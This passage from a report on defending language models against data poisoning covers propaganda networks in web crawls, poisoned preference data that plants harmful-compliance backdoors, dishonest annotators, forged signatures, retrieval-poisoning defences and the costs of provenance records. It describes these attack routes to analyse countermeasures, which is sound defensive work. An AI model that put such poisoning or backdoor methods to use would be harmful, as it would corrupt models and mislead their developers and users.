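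| Articles on sites in Glassbridge, a pro-China network | Many pages, but no article text in those checked | No |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Readable text | Yes, one almost exactly |

The Glassbridge articles were missing from the archive because their pages load the text with a program that Common Crawl doesn't run. The press releases on the same sites load without it. The Doppelgänger result shows that a model doesn't necessarily memorise a page that is in the archive, although the model could have trained on those pages without being able to recite them. The RT result is strong evidence that the model trained on that article or a copy of it, but not that the model would present the article's claims as true. DFRLab says the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models, but these tests can't support a claim that strong.

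A developer who knows about such a network can exclude it by domain alone. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the report on a multilingual European model, says the developers excluded domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and also filtered Russian-language text by topic.

Blocking known propaganda outlets leaves the same claims on other sites. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported a Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of propaganda outlets missed most of the marked pages, because mainstream sites carried such material too. Language models that read the pages did better, though even the best made many mistakes.

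### Contractors and annotators

In fine-tuning, an attacker with a trusted origin would usually be a contractor or annotator paid to write examples or choose the better of two answers. There is little evidence of real attacks. In most research on poisoned fine-tuning sets, the researchers planted the poison themselves, so the results show what a dishonest annotator could achieve but not how often anyone tries. Companies also have little reason to publicise such cases.

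One of these experimental datasets uses poisoned preferences between answers to create a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues found that each of their text-filtering pipelines kept the poisoned and clean versions of the examples at rates within 6.4 percentage points of each other. But those filters were built for web pages, and a developer would probably check purchased examples in other ways.

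A developer has more control over a contractor than over a website, and can verify the contractor's identity and withhold payment. Giving several annotators some of the same questions would expose one who kept choosing odd answers, unless the attacker controlled most of the group. This check would be less useful against a backdoor whose trigger appears only in examples the attacker writes.

### When signatures outlive their algorithms

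Even a signature from an honest publisher may not remain good evidence forever. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so a publisher can't tell from the statement whether its signatures are at risk. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses don't affect the US government's newer post-quantum standards.

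A signature may need to stay reliable for years, whereas a secure connection to a website lasts for minutes and the site can use a stronger algorithm for the next one. For example, an auditor in 2036 may need to check the signature on a tax page from 2026. If attackers can forge that type of signature by then, they could write a false page, date it 2026 and sign it as the tax authority, and the auditor could not tell it from a real one by its signature.

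A trusted timestamp can show that a signature existed before anyone could forge it. Canon (2026) includes such timestamps in the C2PA system that it began offering to news organisations in May. But a timestamping service normally signs its timestamps, so someone has to renew them with a stronger algorithm before the old one fails. Even a signature made before the weaknesses were publicly announced could be forged, because Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses have always existed, and somebody else could have found them earlier and kept quiet.

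An operator can prepare by verifying old signatures while they are still reliable, then signing the results and the documents' hashes with a post-quantum algorithm. Later auditors would have to trust that the operator did this honestly.

### Making these attacks more expensive

None of the usual countermeasures works against every route, but each makes some of them more expensive.

| Measure | Adds most to the cost of | Adds little to the cost of |
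|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Mass comments, fake annotators | Stolen accounts, owners who serve poison openly |
| Limits per source | Flooding from one site or account | Attacks that need only a few items |
| Delay before use | Hijacked accounts and vandalism that others soon notice | Poison that nobody is looking for |
| Corroboration | A false figure on one of many pages | False stories that no reliable source covers |
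| Revocation | Repeated attacks under one identity | Poison spread among a trusted site's good pages |

The effect of a per-source limit depends on what counts as a source. NewsGuard counted about 150 domains in the Pravda network. If a developer accepted at most 100 pages from each domain, the network could still supply about 15,000 pages. Treating the domains as one source would cut that to 100, but someone would first have to discover that they belonged to the same network.

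Delay also helps against attacks that use expired domains or edits timed for a Wikipedia snapshot. But the operator of a tax chatbot can't wait long to add a new allowance.

Corroboration works only while honest sources outnumber false ones. Patil shows that if *k* equally trusted sources give a figure, RAGShield's comparison can tolerate ⌊(*k* − 1)/2⌋ false ones, such as one of three, or two of five. The system's detection rate was 83% with three honest sources, stayed there when one was poisoned, and fell to 46% when all three were. With two poisoned, it still raised many alarms but could flag the correct figure as false. *TriShieldRAG* reports a similar limit for its later checks, which recover the right answer only while poisoned passages are a minority of those retrieved.

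The sources also have to be independent. Patil counts an agency's own publication, the Federal Register notice and the agency's guidance as separate channels. Comparing them would expose someone who altered one of the three, but not someone who changed the figure before the agency sent it to all of them.

Patil argues that an attacker has to overcome three obstacles at once: getting valid credentials, compromising most of the sources, and making the change when the figure is due for an update. The paper multiplies the three probabilities to get the chance of success, which is correct only if the obstacles are independent. They aren't independent for an employee who updates the tax allowance every January, because the job provides the credentials, the right moment and, if other sites copy the authority's page, control of most of the sources. The best chance of stopping that employee is before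 publication, when a colleague can check the new figure against the law that set it.

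## What provenance costs

Much of the cost of provenance is staff time, such as having a colleague check every new figure. The records need little computing, even for a pretraining corpus. Acting on them can be a much bigger burden, because a developer who refuses all data of uncertain origin has to give up most of the web.

### Keeping records for 10 billion documents

Kapelinski and Kreutz measured the cost of records in RAGtrap, their system for tracing chunks in a retrieval index. Each record takes up 575 bytes, and one processor thread can sign 17,961 of them a second. A pretraining corpus might contain 10 billion documents, since Olmo 3's web collection had 9.8 billion left after deduplication. One record per document would require:

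- **Storage:** 10 billion × 575 bytes = 5.75 terabytes
- **Signing:** 10 billion ÷ 17,961 per second ≈ 557,000 seconds, or 6.4 days on one thread

A machine with 64 threads could do the signing in about two and a half hours. Storing the records is more noticeable. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), the multilingual web corpus FineWeb-2 has 5 billion documents and takes up about 8 terabytes compressed. At that rate, 10 billion documents would take up 16 terabytes, and the records would add about a third to that.

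Both costs are tiny compared with the cost of training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on as many tokens as Olmo 3's mixture contained, would need about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. A GPU that managed 400 trillion operations a second would take 173,000 hours. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, reports renting a suitable GPU for $3.52 an hour, which would put the training run at about $600,000. Signing would cost about $540 even if a processor thread cost as much to rent as that GPU, and a thread is far cheaper.

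The estimate assumes one record per document, made once. Recording the duplicates too, so that a developer could later find every address where a text appeared, would require about 39 billion records for Olmo 3's collection, taking 22 terabytes of storage and 25 days on one thread. Splitting each document into seven chunks would multiply the original figures by seven, and a separate attestation for each processing step would multiply them again. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) says Common Crawl grows by 3 to 5 billion pages a month, and signing the new pages would take one thread up to about three days a month.

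Preparing the text can take longer than signing it. According to Patil, RAGShield takes about 6 milliseconds to process each new document, and spends most of that time removing hidden text. At that rate, 10 billion documents would take nearly two years on one thread, though a pretraining pipeline has to clean its text anyway.

The post-quantum signatures in ML-DSA, a US standard, would increase total storage to about 29 terabytes, because each is at least 2,420 bytes long, compared with 64 in RAGtrap. A developer could avoid most of this by signing one hash that covers a large batch of records.

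The estimate also leaves out staff, audits and key management. C2PA's implementation guidance recommends keeping private keys in dedicated hardware or a key management service. Someone also has to renew certificates, confirm that their holders are still entitled to them, and revoke any that are compromised. RAGtrap depends on a single key, and Kapelinski and Kreutz suggest dividing control of it among several parties. These costs depend little on the number of documents, so they burden a small organisation more than a large AI company.

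### What a model loses when data is refused

Nobody seems to have trained a large model only on text of verified origin. The closest substitute is a model trained only on openly licensed text. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe a collection of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books and computer code. To find openly licensed web pages, they searched Common Crawl for licence notices and checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand.

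After filtering, about 1.8 terabytes of text remained, or roughly 460 billion tokens. FineWeb, an ordinary English web corpus, has more than 18.5 trillion tokens, about 40 times as many, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026).

Kandpal and colleagues trained Comma v0.1, a 7-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens, a total they reached by using many of the sources up to six times. The table compares its scores with those of two models trained on unlicensed text.

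| Test | Comma (1 trillion tokens) | Llama 1 7B (1 trillion tokens) | Qwen3 8B (36 trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 42.4 | 34.8 | 77.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 36.5 | 19.9 | 94.5 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 62.6 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 70.8 | 77.2 | 78.2 |
| Average of 11 tests | 54.7 | 53.4 | 71.3 |

Comma did slightly better than Llama 1 on average but much worse on HellaSwag. Performance on that test depends heavily on text such as personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports, and the Common Pile has little of it. People who write such pages are probably among the least likely to sign them.

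The gap between Comma and Qwen3 mostly reflects the amount of training, but a developer limited to the Common Pile could not easily close it. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, nearly 80 times as many as the filtered Common Pile contains. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a version of Comma on 2 trillion tokens, which required repeating some sources 16 times. That version averaged 57.4, between Llama 2 (55.8) and DeepSeekLLM (58.8), which had similar amounts of training.

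Llama 1 dates from 2023, and developers have since become better at selecting web text. Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, made a fairer comparison by training identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The average score was 50% with Comma's data and 57% with FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. Seven percentage points is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much provenance requirements lower a small model's score.

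A different choice of permitted text can reduce that loss in performance. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a dataset that combines mostly permissively licensed text with a large amount of synthetic material. The dataset scored 56% in the same comparison. But its advantage over Comma's data came largely from two tests, and on the other nine it trailed FineWeb-Edu by 5 points. The synthetic material also needs its own provenance records.

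Refusing a small part of the web does much less harm to performance. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed from FineWeb-Edu every site that blocked AI crawlers, which cut the number of tokens by 8%. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The average score was 42.8% without those sites, 42.5% with them, and 42.6% when 1,158 news publishers were also excluded. The losses were in narrower areas, including medicine, facts from tables and lists, and resistance to misleading claims. Because each model trained on the same number of tokens, the test doesn't measure the effect of running short of text.

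The effect is small partly because other sites copy what the excluded ones publish. Removing the blocked sites, including the *New York Times*, reduced the share of documents that contained a long passage from the newspaper by only about a quarter. Copying helps a developer who wants to keep the information, but it can also preserve a false story after its source is removed.

Li fine-tuned a model to read reports of medical trials and decide whether a treatment had changed an outcome. Excluding nearly half the data, by training on only the 1,431 permissively licensed articles out of 2,657, lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, from about 94%.

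### Why a licence is not a verified origin

Training on openly licensed text is not in itself a defence against poisoning, because a licence gives permission to use a text without establishing who wrote it or whether someone has changed it. An attacker can put an open licence on a poisoned page. About 30% of Comma's training mixture came from Stack Exchange, Wikipedia and other wikis, discussions on GitHub, and public chat logs, all places where strangers can write.

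The licence may also be wrong. Kandpal and colleagues describe "license laundering", in which someone republishes a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to give. They left out several datasets for this reason and warn that some laundered text may have got through. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), the report on a Tamil language model, found that one of the model's fine-tuning datasets was labelled with a licence that allows commercial use, although the original data did not allow it. *Dynaword* (2025) describes other cases in which the licence covers only a dataset's packaging and annotations.

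Sites that permit AI crawling can even be less reliable than those that block it. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) cites a finding that, among sites with a robots.txt file (which lists what crawlers may fetch), 60% of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

Unlike the Common Pile, a corpus of signed pages could include a commercial newspaper that signs its articles and sells the developer access, but it would leave out most Stack Exchange posts, which the Common Pile includes. The seven-point loss is therefore only a rough guide to the loss from training on such a corpus.

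### Answers lost in retrieval

No published study seems to have measured how many good answers a retrieval system loses when it searches only trusted sources. The nearest evidence is the earlier test on fictional events, in which TrustRAG discarded most of the passages the model needed. But TrustRAG judged those passages by their content, not their origin.

Patil's rules for RAGShield show how easily a strict policy could remove good sources. A document's trust score can't exceed 0.5 if the operator has checked only its web address. That is below the minimum for financial questions, so the system would refuse an unsigned page from the tax authority itself. Recording a hash when the page arrives raises the limit to 0.6, which is just enough, and finding the same information in several official sources raises it to 0.8. Patil designed these intermediate levels but did not build them.

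Before adopting such a rule, an operator could measure the loss by running a sample of past questions through the system once with the documents the rule would exclude and once without them.

### Authors who cannot safely sign

A signature can endanger its author. Someone who documents abuses by a government may need to hide their name, and a photograph's record of time and place could reveal it. C2PA's guidance offers several ways around this:

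- **Redaction:** The author or a publisher can remove a statement, such as a name, from the provenance record. Readers can still see that someone removed it.
- **Pseudonyms:** A social media platform can issue a certificate to an account, whose owner builds a reputation without giving a legal name.
- **Intermediaries:** A news organisation or charity can check the material and sign it on the author's behalf.
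- **Private arrangements:** A source can create a certificate and give it to a journalist, whose software will then accept that source's files.

None of these is completely safe. C2PA warns that software searching for a lost manifest may find an older, unredacted copy. For similar reasons, it generally advises against storing manifests on distributed ledgers, where nobody can delete them, though it suggests a ledger could hold their hashes. An append-only log of training data that contained authors' names would have the same problem.

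These measures also do little to get an anonymous author's work into a training corpus. The private arrangement depends on a personal relationship, which an author can't have with a pipeline that reads billions of pages. C2PA acknowledges that a manifest from an untrusted signer is no better evidence of origin than an unsupported claim. Under a strict rule, the author would therefore need an intermediary that the developer already trusts, and might have to reveal their identity to it.

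### Small publishers, smaller languages and the trust list

Small publishers have less money for certificates and less of the reputation that makes a certificate useful. In C2PA's example for news, a certificate authority would check that each applicant represents an organisation the public can identify by a unique name. Independent publishers can qualify only once their audience is large enough to make them recognisable, so a new local newspaper could fail the check even if its reporting is accurate.

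Hosting platforms could reduce the work by signing pages for their customers. They already make similar choices on customers' behalf. *Who sets the consent signal?* cites an estimate that publishing software and search-optimisation tools generate at least 10% of robots.txt files. But a platform that signed every customer's pages would also sign spammers' pages.

A strict rule would also limit the available data more in some languages than in others. Kandpal and colleagues filtered the Common Pile for English. *The German Commons* (2025) collected 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, about a third as many as the Common Pile, and languages with fewer publishers and digitised archives would presumably have much less. By contrast, the web corpus in *HPLT 3.0* (2025) has about 30 trillion tokens, close to half of them in languages other than English. Excluding sites that block crawlers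 had a different effect in *Apertus* (2025), which reports losing more tokens from English data than from data in other languages.

Whoever chooses the list of trusted signers decides which publishers a strict system can use. Under C2PA's guidance, application developers should discourage users from adding or removing individual authorities, but can let them choose between whole lists. The AI company would normally choose the list for a training corpus, and the public would have no say.

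Some of these choices are political. The openly licensed news in the Common Pile includes Meduza, a Russian outlet in exile, and Tasnim, an Iranian agency close to the Revolutionary Guards. The Russian government would exclude Meduza from any list it controlled, and many Western developers would exclude Tasnim. C2PA mentions letting digital token holders vote on a list, but that could give control to whoever bought the most tokens. Publishing the list, with reasons for each exclusion and a way to appeal, would at least make the decisions easier to challenge.

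### Where the costs are worth paying

The table applies RAGtrap's figures to all three stages, assuming seven chunks per page in the company's index.

| | Company index (100,000 pages) | Fine-tuning set (100,000 examples) | Web corpus (10 billion documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing on one thread | 39 seconds | 6 seconds | 6.4 days |
| Storage for records | 400 megabytes | 58 megabytes | 5.75 terabytes |
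| Main cost of a strict rule | Staff time to approve outside documents | Replacing refused examples | Loss of nearly all the text |

Provenance is easiest for a company, which can sign its own documents. C2PA notes that an organisation can do this with the system it already uses to issue digital credentials to employees. Patil estimates that all of RAGShield's checks together add about 10 milliseconds to a question that typically takes 500. The company still has to decide how to handle documents from customers and suppliers, but it can ask the employee who needs a document to vouch for it.

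For a fine-tuning set, a developer can make provenance records a condition of payment and order replacements for any examples it rejects. Li's result suggests that even losing half the data may do only modest harm, at least on a narrow task. The developer also has to protect the workers' identities, perhaps by letting the contractor keep the names and put only a code in each record.

Requiring publishers' signatures for a web corpus would currently cost far too much, but keeping records would not. In the example above, signing the records cost at most $540, while training cost about $600,000. Signing would therefore be worthwhile even if the records had only a one in a thousand chance of exposing a bad source in time to prevent a second training run.
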